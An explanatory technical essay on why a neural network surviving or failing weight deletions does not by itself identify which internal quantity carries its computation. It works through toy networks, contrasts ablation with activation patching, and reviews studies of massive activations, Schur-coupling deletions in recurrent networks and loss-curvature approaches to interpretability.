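# Causal identification of an internal coordinate versus function preservation under weight perturbation

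## The question, and a small network that shows why it is hard

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The hidden activity, meaning the intermediate values the network computes on the way to its output, varies from one input to the next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing the network's mechanisms, and the activity as what those mechanisms act on.

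One common way to study a trained network is to change some of its weights, run it again and see what still works. Such a change is called a weight perturbation. Usually, some perturbations leave the network's behaviour intact while others of comparable size wreck it. This perturbation asymmetry appears, for instance, in recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activity back in at each step) that keep working after losing some of their connections. The asymmetry alone does not show that the harmful deletions removed part of the mechanism and the harmless ones removed spare connections.

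That reading conflates two claims, "behaviour survives (or fails) when this is perturbed" and "this quantity carries the computation". The first reports an experimental result. The second needs causal identification, which is evidence that rules out every rival account of which quantity carries the computation, or at least narrows them to a stated equivalence class, a set of accounts that the available evidence cannot distinguish. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues draw this distinction for circuits, the groups of parts that researchers credit with a behaviour. They argue that if deleting a circuit changes the behaviour, this supports a claim about the effect of that deletion on the tested prompts, but does not yet show that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

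### The terms

An internal coordinate is a single number computed from a network's hidden activity. It can be the value of one neuron, or it can combine many neurons by projecting the vector of all their activities onto a chosen direction in activation space. Weights have their own space, with one axis per weight, and a direction there describes a way of changing the network. It helps to specify which space a direction belongs to, because moving the activity along a direction in activation space alters one run, while moving the weights along a direction in weight space alters every later run.

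The readout is the set of weights that turns hidden activity into the output. Ablation means removing a part, usually by setting a weight or an activation to zero or to an average value. Zero is the popular choice, but as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for the network. The choice of value matters a good deal.

Function preservation means that the input-output behaviour stays within a stated tolerance on a stated set of inputs. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. A perturbation Δ preserves function on the input set X, with tolerance ε, if

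|f(x; θ + Δ) − f(x; θ)| ≤ ε for every x in X.

"The network still works" has no definite meaning unless X and ε are specified, as even a very small network shows.

### A network with four weights

Consider

y = g · sign(a1·h1 + a2·h2 + k·z)

The input x is either −1 or +1. Two hidden neurons copy it, so h1 = h2 = x. The third hidden neuron, z, is 0 on all the test inputs. The weights are a1 = a2 = g = 1 and k = 3. The sign function returns +1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and, by convention, 0 for zero. In the intact network, the sum inside the brackets is 2x, so the output y equals x.

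Now delete weights by setting them to zero.

| Deleted | Sum inside the sign | y when x = +1 | y when x = −1 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2x | +1 | −1 | intact |
| a1 | x | +1 | −1 | survives |
| a2 | x | +1 | −1 | survives |
| k | 2x | +1 | −1 | survives |
| g | 2x | 0 | 0 | fails |
| a1 and a2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | fails |

The size of the weight change does not explain the asymmetry. Deleting a1 and deleting g each move the weights by a distance of 1, but only deleting g does harm. Deleting k moves them three times as far and has no effect.

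Deleting a2 is harmless because h1 and h2 are redundant, so either neuron alone is enough, whereas deleting k is harmless because z is never active on the test inputs. If z is 1 and x is −1, the sum is −2 + 3 = 1, so the intact network outputs +1, but without k it outputs −1. The weight that looked most disposable can therefore outweigh the other two combined, and testing only on the original inputs would not reveal this.

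Single deletions don't distinguish a2 from k. But if a1 has already been deleted, deleting a2 destroys the network's function, while deleting k still does no harm. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves the general point by constructing two parts with the same activity, the same influence on the output for small changes, and the same single-deletion effect. One is a backup that takes over when the primary part is removed, and the other is irrelevant. Measuring the intact network's parts one at a time in these ways therefore cannot distinguish the backup from the irrelevant part.

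In the sign network, deleting one part doesn't change how the others behave. For example, h1 has the same value with or without a2. In large networks, later parts may change their behaviour after a deletion, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives this as a reason why ablation can understate what a part contributed.

Deleting g is fatal, but g is 1 for every input, so it carries no information about x. It only scales a value computed elsewhere. Whether a change to g counts as fatal also depends on the tolerance. Reducing g from 1 to 0.01 shrinks the output to 0.01x, which is a failure if the output must stay within 0.1 of the original, but not if only its sign matters.

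Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran the single-deletion experiment at scale on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip of an early games console, removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A smaller group stopped only some of the games. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is still not a "Donkey Kong transistor", because it implements a simple function, such as adding binary digits, that the game happened to depend on.

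### Swapping values between two runs

Besides deletion, we can use an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. We run the sign network once with x = +1 (the donor) and once with x = −1 (the receiver). During the receiver's run, we overwrite one value with its value from the donor's run, then let the rest of the computation go on as usual. Without the intervention, the receiver outputs −1.

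Swapping g replaces 1 with 1 and swapping z replaces 0 with 0, so neither swap changes anything. Swapping h1 alone gives a sum of 1 − 1 = 0 and an output of 0, which is neither run's answer. Swapping h1 and h2 together gives a sum of 2 and an output of +1, so the receiver now gives the donor's answer.

The swaps therefore sort the parts differently from the deletions. The weight g has no effect in the swaps, although deleting it breaks the network. The units h1 and h2, which were dispensable under deletion, together carry the answer. The projection of the activity (h1, h2, z) onto the direction (1, 1, 0) in activation space can serve as a single coordinate for the answer, because h1 and h2 always move together on real inputs. Swapping h1 alone breaks that pattern by producing an off-distribution state, h1 = +1 and h2 = −1, that no input causes, and this partly explains the output of 0.

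Why the two experiments disagree is a matter of arithmetic, which Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, worked out for networks whose parts add into a sum and whose decision is the sign of that sum. Let part i contribute βᵢαᵢ(x), where βᵢ is fixed and αᵢ depends on the input. Swapping the part from donor A into receiver B moves the sum by

βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)),

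the contrast between the two runs. Deleting it moves the sum by

−βᵢαᵢ(B),

which depends only on the part's level in the receiver. In the sign network h1 has a level of −1 in the receiver and a contrast of 2. Deleting it takes the sum from −2 to −1, still safely negative, while swapping it takes the sum all the way to 0. The weight g multiplies the result and so falls outside the formula, but the same distinction accounts for it: its level is 1 and its contrast is 0.

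Neither quantity limits the other. In the smallest case of Khemais's construction, two parts each contribute −½ in the receiver and 1 in the donor. The receiver's sum is −1. Deleting one part changes the sum to −½, so the decision stands, but replacing one part with the donor's changes it to +½, so the decision flips. Either part is therefore enough to change the answer, even though neither is necessary to keep it. Khemais also saw this in a small trained transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models). A swap at one site pushed the output past the donor's own, although deleting that site's weights left most answers of the receiver's kind correct.

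The disagreement arises because a deletion puts in zero, while a swap puts in a value that means something else. The choice between editing weights and editing activity does not in itself cause it. Within a single run, deleting a2 has the same effect as setting h2 to zero, since a2·h2 is 0 either way, and Khemais proves a general version of this for edits to one component.

A harmless deletion therefore does not show that a part is unused, because h2 feeds the sum on every run. It also does not show that the information is gone, because x can still be read from h2 when h1 is zero. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found the same in trained models. Jiang used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity from the hidden activity, deleted the direction it found, and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. A harmful deletion also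 does not show that a part carries information, because g carries none.

### Necessary parts and information-carrying parts

Large language models contain something very like g. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few activations that are thousands of times larger than is typical and hardly depend on the input. In LLaMA2-7B, a layer's output for a short sentence has at most four of them among roughly 40,000 activations. Setting these four to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average values left it at 68.94%. Similarly, in the sign network, replacing g with its average over all inputs, which is 1, changes nothing.

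The result holds up well on other models, though the harm from zeroing varies. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-3B raised its perplexity from 7.26 to above 18,000, while replacing them with their averages left it at 7.26. In Microsoft's Phi-4, zeroing them only raised perplexity from 6.08 to 6.23. They could not find a clear indicator of which models zeroing would harm. A trained network can also depend on a part that the task does not require. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), massive activations act as implicit parameters, and changes to the architecture can suppress them with no measurable loss in language modelling.

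*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) studies the reverse case, a part that matters more for its content than for its presence, by applying both zeroing and swapping to the same components. It scores a component by the mean squared change in the output under swapping minus the mean squared change under zeroing, each divided by twice the output's variance. A positive score means that wrong content does more harm than no content, while a negative score marks what the paper calls a substrate, a component that the computation needs regardless of its content. The paper chooses donors that resemble the receiver. If we instead draw donors at random from the two inputs, which is simpler, h1 in the sign network scores +0.25 and g scores −0.5.

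Guo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and replaced the output of one early block with its output on a prompt about the Cologne Carnival. The right answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place among the model's predictions to 95th. Across their factual prompts, this block ranked ninth of 24 in importance when measured by zeroing, but first when measured by their method. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) covers every subset of a group of neurons in language models from three families, and finds that the results of zeroing neurons disagree completely with the results of swapping in values from other inputs for the same neurons.

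Most parts of real networks won't be as clean as h1 or g. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) in the Qwen model. Removing the head damaged the model's arithmetic with clock times. A probe could read task information from the head's activity, and restoring that activity on the same prompt repaired 82% of the damage. When Quirke moved the activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where the donor prompt also asked for subtraction. This test therefore gives no evidence that the head carries the choice of operation, although the earlier results might suggest that it does.

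Neuroscientists draw the same distinction with the terms "instructive" and "permissive", which Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) borrow from songbird research in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*. An instructive brain area supplies information that the computation uses. A permissive area only sets the general level of activity elsewhere, but silencing it still disrupts the behaviour. Quintana and colleagues found that briefly silencing the primary visual cortex made mice much worse at detecting faint patterns, which alone fits either role. The mice recovered under continuous silencing, but the deficit returned when brief silencing resumed. They took this as evidence for an instructive role, because a downstream area that had adjusted to the loss should have stayed adjusted.

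Researchers draw different lessons from cases like these. Some think that mapping sensitivity to weight changes carefully enough reveals the mechanism. Others think that only setting a coordinate's value and checking the predicted effect on the output can identify what carries the computation. Sceptics think that even this test usually leaves several mechanisms possible. For those with practical aims, reliable control over the behaviour is enough, whichever mechanism produces it.

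## A test case: recurrent networks that survive losing some of their connections

A recurrent network applies the same matrix of weights at every time step, so deleting connections affects every step. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, trained small recurrent networks on four tasks, deleted groups of connections, and measured how well each network still performed. On a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy, one deletion left a network's accuracy at 100% and another reduced it to 64%.

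### The network and its Schur coordinates

At each time step t, the network computes

h_t = tanh(W_in x_t + W h_{t−1}),  y_t = W_out h_t.

Here x_t is the input, h_t is the vector of hidden activity (initially zero), and y_t is the output. The function tanh squashes each neuron's total to between −1 and 1. W_in carries the input to the hidden neurons, W feeds each step's hidden activity into the next step, and W_out is the readout. Dräger's deletions change only W.

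The entries of W are hard to compare across networks, because neuron 5 in one network need not do the job of neuron 5 in another. Dräger therefore rewrites the matrix using the real Schur decomposition,

W = QTQᵀ.

The columns of Q are orthogonal directions in activation space, each a pattern of activity across the whole network. T describes how these patterns drive one another from one step to the next. Its entries are zero below the diagonal blocks, so the influence runs one way, from later patterns to earlier ones, as *Properties of networks with partially structured and partially random connectivity* (2013) explains for linear networks.

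Dräger splits T into B + N. B holds the spectral blocks on the diagonal, which contain the eigenvalues. In a linear network, an eigenvalue determines how quickly a pattern fades or grows on its own. A two-by-two block describes a pair of patterns that turn into each other, as in a rotation. N holds the one-way couplings between blocks. A matrix is normal if its complex Schur form has no such couplings.

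A linear network with only two patterns, u and v, shows what a coupling does:

u_{t+1} = 0.9u_t + v_t
v_{t+1} = 0.5v_t

The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, and N consists of one coupling of strength 1, from v to u. Start with v = 1 and u = 0. Over the next three steps, v falls to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, while u rises to 1, 1.4 and 1.51 before it starts to fade. Without the coupling, u would stay at 0. The temporary growth depends on the coupling because activity in a stable normal network can only shrink, as *Nonnormal amplification in random balanced neuronal networks* (Hennequin, Vogels and Gerstner, 2012) explains.

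Training tends to create such couplings. *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) reports on networks that started from orthogonal matrices, which are normal because they only rotate or reflect the activity. Every network that learned its task became nonnormal, and the trained weights contained a hidden chain with stronger connections in the forward direction.

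Dräger sorts the eigenvalues by size, from largest to smallest. The leading group, R, contains the patterns whose eigenvalues are at least 90% as large as the largest one, and the complement, C, contains the rest. This gives three groups of couplings:

- T_RR, among the leading patterns
- T_CC, among the complement patterns
- T_C→R, from the complement into the leading patterns

There is no group from R to C, because that part of T is zero. The separation is less complete in a tanh network than in a linear one, because the tanh acts on individual neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Patterns can therefore still affect one another after Dräger deletes the couplings between them.

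To delete a group, Dräger sets its entries in T to zero, rebuilds W and runs the network with the input weights and the readout unchanged. The deletion is an approximate stabilizer, or ε-stabilizer, if

d(f_W, f_W̃) ≤ ε,

where f_W and f_W̃ are the outputs of the intact and the damaged network over whole runs, and d measures how far apart they are on the task's inputs. In other words, the deletion preserves function. Dräger counts a harmless deletion as a "candidate approximate functional invariance" only if it also removes a non-negligible share of T. Otherwise a deletion could pass simply by removing almost nothing.

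### The copy task

In the copy task, the network receives a sequence of eight symbols, each made up of eight plus or minus signs. The input then goes to zero, and the network has to reproduce the sequence. Accuracy is the share of correct signs in the first 128 symbols it produces.

Dräger trained networks of several sizes and constructions on this task and reports the results of deleting connections in two 72-neuron networks that solved it. The "dense orthogonal" network started from an orthogonal matrix, and training could change every entry freely.

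| Couplings deleted | Accuracy | Accuracy with T_CC deleted as well |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| T_RR | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| T_C→R | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| T_RR and T_C→R | 0.624 | 0.624 |

Deleting T_CC makes practically no difference in any row. The lower rows also suggest that T_CC is not a backup for T_RR or T_C→R, since deleting it has no larger effect once they are gone.

It is less clear that the harmless and harmful deletions are of comparable size. The leading group takes up 64 of the 72 dimensions, leaving eight for the complement, so T_CC has at most 28 entries while T_C→R has 512. The number of entries does not determine how large they are, but it is a reason not to treat the two deletions as equal in size and different only in location.

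For the other network, Dräger kept W in a normal form throughout training by using the Cayley transform, a formula that produces orthogonal matrices. This network also copies perfectly, and its accuracy stays at 1.000 after T_CC or T_C→R is deleted. These deletions remove almost nothing, because the network has almost no one-way couplings, so the unchanged accuracy is not evidence that it tolerates damage.

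The Cayley network is still informative because it copies almost entirely without the T_C→R couplings, which the dense network needs. These couplings are therefore necessary for the dense network's method of copying, but not for copying in general.

Dräger writes on the conference's page for *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* that the dense network solves the task "through complement-linked interactions". The deletions support the weaker claim that the network needs them. T_C→R could carry the stored symbols. It could also keep the activity in a state from which the leading patterns can replay symbols they already hold, much as g in the sign network was necessary without carrying information about the input. Deleting the whole group gives low accuracy in both cases.

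### Three other tasks

Dräger then trained 64-neuron networks on three tasks common in neuroscience, using three random seeds (three separately trained networks) for each:

- Flip-flop: the network remembers the latest nonzero signal on each of three channels.
- Sine generation: the network produces a wave at a frequency set by the input.
- Context-dependent integration: the network adds up one stream of evidence over time and ignores another, depending on a context signal.

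Error is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect output and 1 for a network that always outputs the target's average. The intact networks had errors of 0.0048, 0.0036 and 0.0104 respectively. The table gives the rise in error after each deletion, with the standard error over the three seeds.

| Task | T_CC deleted | T_C→R deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 0.050 ± 0.005 | 0.095 ± 0.009 |
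| Sine generation | 2.08 ± 0.23 | 1.73 ± 0.34 |
| Context-dependent integration | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.37 ± 0.16 |

Deleting T_CC is harmless in copying but is the most damaging deletion in sine generation and integration. Without T_CC, the integration networks do barely better than a constant output, and the sine networks do much worse than one. Deleting T_RR, which reduced the copying network's accuracy by an eighth, has almost no effect in flip-flop and little in sine generation.

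The flip-flop result depends on the tolerance. Deleting T_CC multiplies the error by about eleven, yet the network still accounts for roughly 95% of the variance. Both deletions in that row preserve function if the error is allowed to rise by 0.1, but neither does if it is allowed to rise by only 0.01.

The ranking of the couplings also depends on how we measure damage. Dräger treats the raw rise in error as the main result, but also divides it by the share of T that the deletion removed, to find small groups with outsized effects. By this second measure, the most sensitive group in sine generation is T_C→R, at 21.1 ± 5.1, ahead of T_CC at 12.3 ± 1.5. Deleting T_CC raises the error more in total because it removes more of T. The averages imply that this deletion removed about 17% of T, measured by its norm, compared with about 8% for T_C→R.

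Each network's own eigenvalues determine which patterns belong to C, so the label refers to a position in a sorted list. The couplings in T_CC can do quite different things in different networks, so T_CC is not a single component that some tasks need and others don't.

The sample is small, with two networks for copying and three for each of the other tasks. This matters because networks that perform equally well can differ a great deal inside. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, including flip-flop and sine generation. Making the tasks harder made the networks' activity over time more alike but their weights less alike. The weights that one network can lose may therefore differ from those that another can lose, even if both compute in a similar way.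 Dräger concludes only that no single group of couplings is always safe to remove.

### Why a harmless deletion may not remove an idle part

Dräger also points out that the tasks are simple, so the hidden activity may stay within a few directions of activation space. A deletion could then be harmless because it misses the directions that the readout uses, or those in which the activity is largest, rather than because the deleted coupling has no computational role. The experiments do not separate these explanations. Doing so would require measuring how the deleted directions overlap with the activity and the readout.

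In the two-pattern network, deleting a coupling can greatly change the hidden activity without changing the output. If the readout uses only v, deleting the coupling from v to u changes u at the third step from 1.51 to 0, but the output stays exactly the same. If the readout used u, the deletion would change the output. Even then, it would be harmless if the test inputs never activated v, just as deleting k was harmless in the sign network.

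There is good evidence that the weights of trained networks can change this much without impairing performance. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 tanh networks of 100 neurons on each of two tasks that Dräger also used, integration and sine generation. Fewer than ten dimensions captured over 95% of the variance in the activity. They then looked for directions whose removal from the weight matrix most changed the network's next step from states the network visits. Matrices rebuilt from 15 such directions for integration, and 29 for sine generation, kept the original performance, which they defined as an error of up to four times the intact network's.

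When Krause and colleagues instead chose the directions using random states, the rebuilt networks performed much worse. Choosing the largest components of the weight matrix was also inefficient, and two example networks needed 88 and 86 of them. In one integration network, performance collapsed when the 61st component was added to the first 60, because trials that should have ended in one choice now ended in the other. The size of a weight component is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and the states the network visits matter a good deal.

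This supports the explanation Dräger leaves open, but it does not confirm it for T_CC. Krause and colleagues did not study the copy task, and deleting T_CC ruined performance on the two tasks they studied.

Dräger deliberately does not try to close the gap by fitting a new readout after each deletion, because that would answer a different question. In the two-pattern network with a readout that uses u, if v starts at p, the intact network outputs 1.51p at the third step. Without the coupling, u stays at 0, so the output is 0 and the function is lost. But v still equals 0.125p, so a new readout could multiply v by 12.08 and recover the original output exactly.

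Keeping the old readout tests whether the network still performs its task, while fitting a new one tests whether the information needed for the task is still present anywhere in the activity, as Jiang's new probes also did. This deletion fails the first test but passes the second. Neither result shows that the network had been using v the way the new readout does.

### How far the coordinates are the analyst's choice

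The Schur decomposition of a matrix is not unique. An analyst can put the eigenvalues in any order by choosing Q appropriately, as Higham (2022), in *What Is a Schur Decomposition?*, notes. In the complex version of the decomposition, the total size of the one-way couplings is the same whichever order the analyst chooses, since it equals

‖N‖² = ‖W‖² − Σ|λᵢ|²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. But the order affects which patterns the couplings connect, and so how the total divides among groups such as T_RR, T_CC and T_C→R.

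Even the direction of a coupling can depend on the order in which we list the eigenvalues. In the two-pattern network, the coupling runs from the fast-fading pattern (eigenvalue 0.5) into the slow-fading one (eigenvalue 0.9). If we list 0.5 first, the decomposition produces two new patterns, and the coupling runs from the slow-fading pattern into the fast-fading one, still with strength 1. Both are descriptions of the same network with the same behavior.

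Hennequin and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in random networks. When they chose the Schur patterns arbitrarily, the couplings into some patterns tended to be larger than those into others, and the differences were hard to characterise. When they fixed the last pattern to be uniform activity across all neurons, the couplings into all the other patterns had the same typical size.

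Dräger's Schur patterns have an advantage over the eigenvectors of W, the more obvious choice of coordinates, because they are always at right angles to each other. Eigenvectors can be nearly parallel in strongly nonnormal networks, which makes deletions very sensitive to small errors. Dräger also fixed the 90% threshold in advance.

Thresholds of 85% and 95% gave the same results for the copying networks because the split did not change. At all three thresholds, the dense network had 64 leading dimensions and the Cayley network had 68. The results therefore don't depend on the exact threshold, but this check doesn't show what a different ordering would have given. The deletions are real interventions with real effects in any coordinates, but the claim that T_CC or T_C→R is a natural unit of the network's computation needs separate evidence.

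### Large activity and output can lie in different directions

Dräger's caveat mentions both the directions that the readout uses and the directions in which activity varies most, known as the leading principal components. It is tempting to treat these as the same. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, show that they can be almost perpendicular. For an output z that the readout weights w produce from activity x,

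z = ρ‖w‖‖x‖,

where ρ is the correlation between the readout direction and the activity. A network with small readout weights needs a high ρ to produce a large enough output, so its activity lines up with the readout. Schuessler and colleagues call this the aligned regime. With large readout weights, a high ρ would make the output too large, and stable dynamics prevent the network from simply shrinking its activity. Such networks end up in the oblique regime, where the readout uses small components of the activity and the largest components point elsewhere.

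One network of each type was trained to produce a signal that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise on command. In the aligned network, the two largest components of the activity were enough to reconstruct the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, where 1 is perfect). In the oblique network, the two largest components recovered almost none of the output (R² = 0.005), and a good reconstruction required eight. The oblique network's largest components rotated in the same direction for both commands, although its output rotated in opposite directions.

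Schuessler and colleagues then shifted the activity once in the middle of a run. A shift along the largest component left a lasting change in the timing of the output in both networks. A shift of the same size along the readout direction had a lasting effect only in the aligned network. In the oblique network it caused a much bigger immediate jump in the output, which then returned to its original course. Across five tasks, aligned networks were about equally vulnerable to both kinds of shift, while shifts along the readout did much less lasting damage in oblique networks. The difference arises because the feedback loops that sustain the activity run mainly along the largest components.

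An oblique network has at least two candidates for the coordinate that carries the computation: the projection onto the readout direction, which determines the current output, and the projections onto the largest components, which help determine later outputs. A deletion could disrupt one and spare the other, so the measured harm would depend on when we measure it. Dräger did not measure whether the trained networks were oblique or aligned. According to Schuessler and colleagues, the default settings of standard software produce large readout weights, which lead to oblique networks or, if there is no noise in training, to unstable solutions. We therefore can't safely assume that Dräger's networks were aligned.

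A direction can also matter when the activity along it is small and the readout gives it no weight. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) describes networks trained to reproduce a signal recorded from the brains of mice that had to remember a choice during a delay. The experiments disturbed the networks' activity during the delay, along the directions that encode the choice and along the remaining, "residual" directions. In networks whose training favoured low activity, some residual directions had a strong influence, and pushing the activity along them could flip the final choice. These networks relied on strongly nonnormal weights. The two-pattern network shows how one-way couplings make this possible, because the starting value of v determines all later values of u even though a readout of u gives v no weight.

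## The view that sensitivity to weight changes reveals the mechanism

Dräger deleted a few large groups of couplings. Some interpretability researchers want to test weight changes far more thoroughly, because they expect the full pattern of harmless and harmful changes to describe the mechanism itself. They argue that if a change to the weights leaves the function exactly as it was, then whatever changed is not part of how the network computes that function. They therefore propose finding all such changes and describing the network in a way that ignores them, which they believe would leave only the mechanism.

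*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) supports this view, arguing that many of a trained network's parameters are "not involved in the computation" and hide the structure of the rest. The paper uses "degeneracy" to mean that many settings of the weights give the same function. In an attention head, for example, two successive matrices affect the output only through their product, so the individual entries of either matrix mean little.

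They also have a reason to expect a lot of degeneracy. Singular learning theory, which studies models where many parameter settings give the same function, predicts that training favours more degenerate solutions and that these generalise better. If so, the directions in which the weights can change without changing the function are a clue to what the network learned.

### Flat and steep directions in weight space

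Let δ be a small change to the weights. To first order, the output on input x changes by

f(x; θ + δ) − f(x; θ) ≈ J(x)·δ,

where the Jacobian J(x) has one column per weight, giving the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. If J(x)·δ is zero for every input in the test set, small steps along δ preserve the function.

We can also look at the loss, the number that training makes small. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the first term that matters is the curvature:

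L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ δᵀ·H·δ.

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and a step of length s along one with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λs². A direction is flat if λ is near zero and steep if λ is large.

The ordinary training loss isn't quite right for this purpose. Two different functions can have the same average loss, and a network that has not finished training may not sit at a minimum. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the changed network and those of the original. The original weights are always a minimum of this loss, and its curvature is tied directly to the Jacobian:

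½ δᵀ·H·δ = (1/n) Σₓ ‖J(x)·δ‖².

A direction is then perfectly flat exactly when it leaves the output on all n inputs unchanged to first order.

Suppose the network f = w1·w2·x has both weights equal to 1 and is tested on the inputs −1 and +1. Its Jacobian with respect to the weights is (x, x), so J·δ is zero for weight changes δ along (1, −1) and largest along (1, 1).

| Step | New weights | Output at x = 1 | Loss predicted from curvature | Actual behavioural loss |
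|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 along (1, −1) | 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 along (1, 1) | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.04 | 0.0441 |
| 1 along (1, −1) | 2 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two steps have the same length, but one changes the output by 1% and the other by 21%, which is the simplest form of perturbation asymmetry. The third step goes ten times as far in the direction that changed the output by only 1%, and it destroys the function. This can happen because a zero eigenvalue only describes the immediate neighbourhood of the trained weights.

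The protected direction mixes both weights and doesn't identify either one as the carrier. The two weights have equal sensitivities, and deleting either one destroys the network's function. Defenders of this view would point out, correctly, that the protected direction still shows that only the product w1·w2 matters, not the separate values. But the product is the same for every input, so it describes what the network does to x and is not an internal coordinate that carries x.

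Bushnaq and colleagues use this idea to count a network's effective parameters. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the original whose behavioural loss is below ε. If V grows in proportion to ε^λ, the network has 2λ effective parameters. In the two-weight network, these settings form a thin strip whose width grows as the square root of ε, so λ is ½ and the network has one effective parameter.

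The count depends on the tolerance ε. For a single weight with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small, the count is 1 when ε is tiny but ½ when ε is large enough for the w⁴ term to dominate. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the choice of ε as an open problem and suggest choosing it to suit the question being studied. For example, if we compare several networks trained on the same task, ε could be about as large as the differences between them.

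*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), an early attempt to turn the theory into a tool, describes a way of rewriting a network's activity that drops whatever does not affect the output. The method isolated the relevant features in small networks trained on modular addition and on image classification, but in two small language models its features were no easier to interpret than the activity's principal components.

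### Flat on average does not mean unused

A Hessian averages curvature over the data, so it can hide directions that matter to only a few examples. Suppose a network has memorised 100 examples and uses a different weight direction for each. Along any one of these directions, the curvature is 10 for the example that uses it and 0 for the other 99, so the average is 0.1. A direction that all the examples share, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. The direction that is vital to one example therefore looks ten times flatter than the shared one.

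Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found this pattern in trained networks. The full Hessian of such a model is too large to compute, so they approximated it separately for each weight matrix. They measured the covariance of the activations entering the matrix and the covariance of the loss gradients at its output. An eigenvector v of the first covariance and an eigenvector u of the second define a weight component uvᵀ, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates its curvature.

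They trained image classifiers with random labels on 10% of the images. A network can only learn a random label by memorising it, so these images provided a partial ground truth. In the last layer, the steepest tenth of the directions responded more than twice as strongly to ordinary images as to memorised ones. In one layer of the open language model OLMo-2 7B, the steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text than to memorised text, while the flattest half responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text.

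Merullo and colleagues then deleted the flat components from the language model. As they had hoped, it recited far less memorised text, but it also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. It largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer factual questions when the prompt supplied the fact. Flat components that look dispensable on average can therefore be necessary for some inputs. This result is more a reason to measure sensitivity on particular data, as two of the three research programmes below do, than a refutation of the view that sensitivity reveals mechanism.

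### The sensitivity of individual weights

The most direct programme assigns a number to each weight. Muriithi, Thapar and Berndt (2026), in *Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Though Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity*, define the sensitivity of weight i as the root mean square, over a set of probe inputs, of the output's derivative with respect to that weight:

Sᵢ = √(average over x of ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖² / number of outputs).

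Squaring before averaging keeps a weight from scoring zero merely because it raises some outputs and lowers others.

The raw score has a serious flaw because it can rank weights differently in networks that compute the same function. In the two-weight network, weights of 1 and 1 give sensitivities of 1 and 1. Weights of 2 and 0.5 give the same function but sensitivities of 0.5 and 2. Muriithi and colleagues correct for such rescalings by measuring each weight's contribution in units of its own sensitivity.

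They use these derivatives to ask how a network's weights encode a symmetry. Suppose a classifier has learned a pattern and we want to rotate it slightly. The rotation requires some change η in the function, and each column of J is the effect of a small change in one weight. Solving J·c ≈ η by least squares gives the weight direction c that best approximates η. The remaining error is the part of η that no small adjustment of the weights can produce.

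Muriithi and colleagues trained networks to separate an inner disc from the ring around it, using either the whole ring or only a 90° wedge. For each network they computed one weight direction that should rotate the learned function and another that should make it vary less with angle. The function changed as predicted when they recomputed these directions after every small step. When they kept the original directions, trained networks drifted from the prediction much more than untrained ones did.

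They repeated the test on networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons that learn the motion of a particle in a rotationally symmetric force field. The true symmetry is known exactly in this case. They probed the learned force at 480 points, on 15 circles with 32 angles each, and found the same drift when they held the direction fixed.

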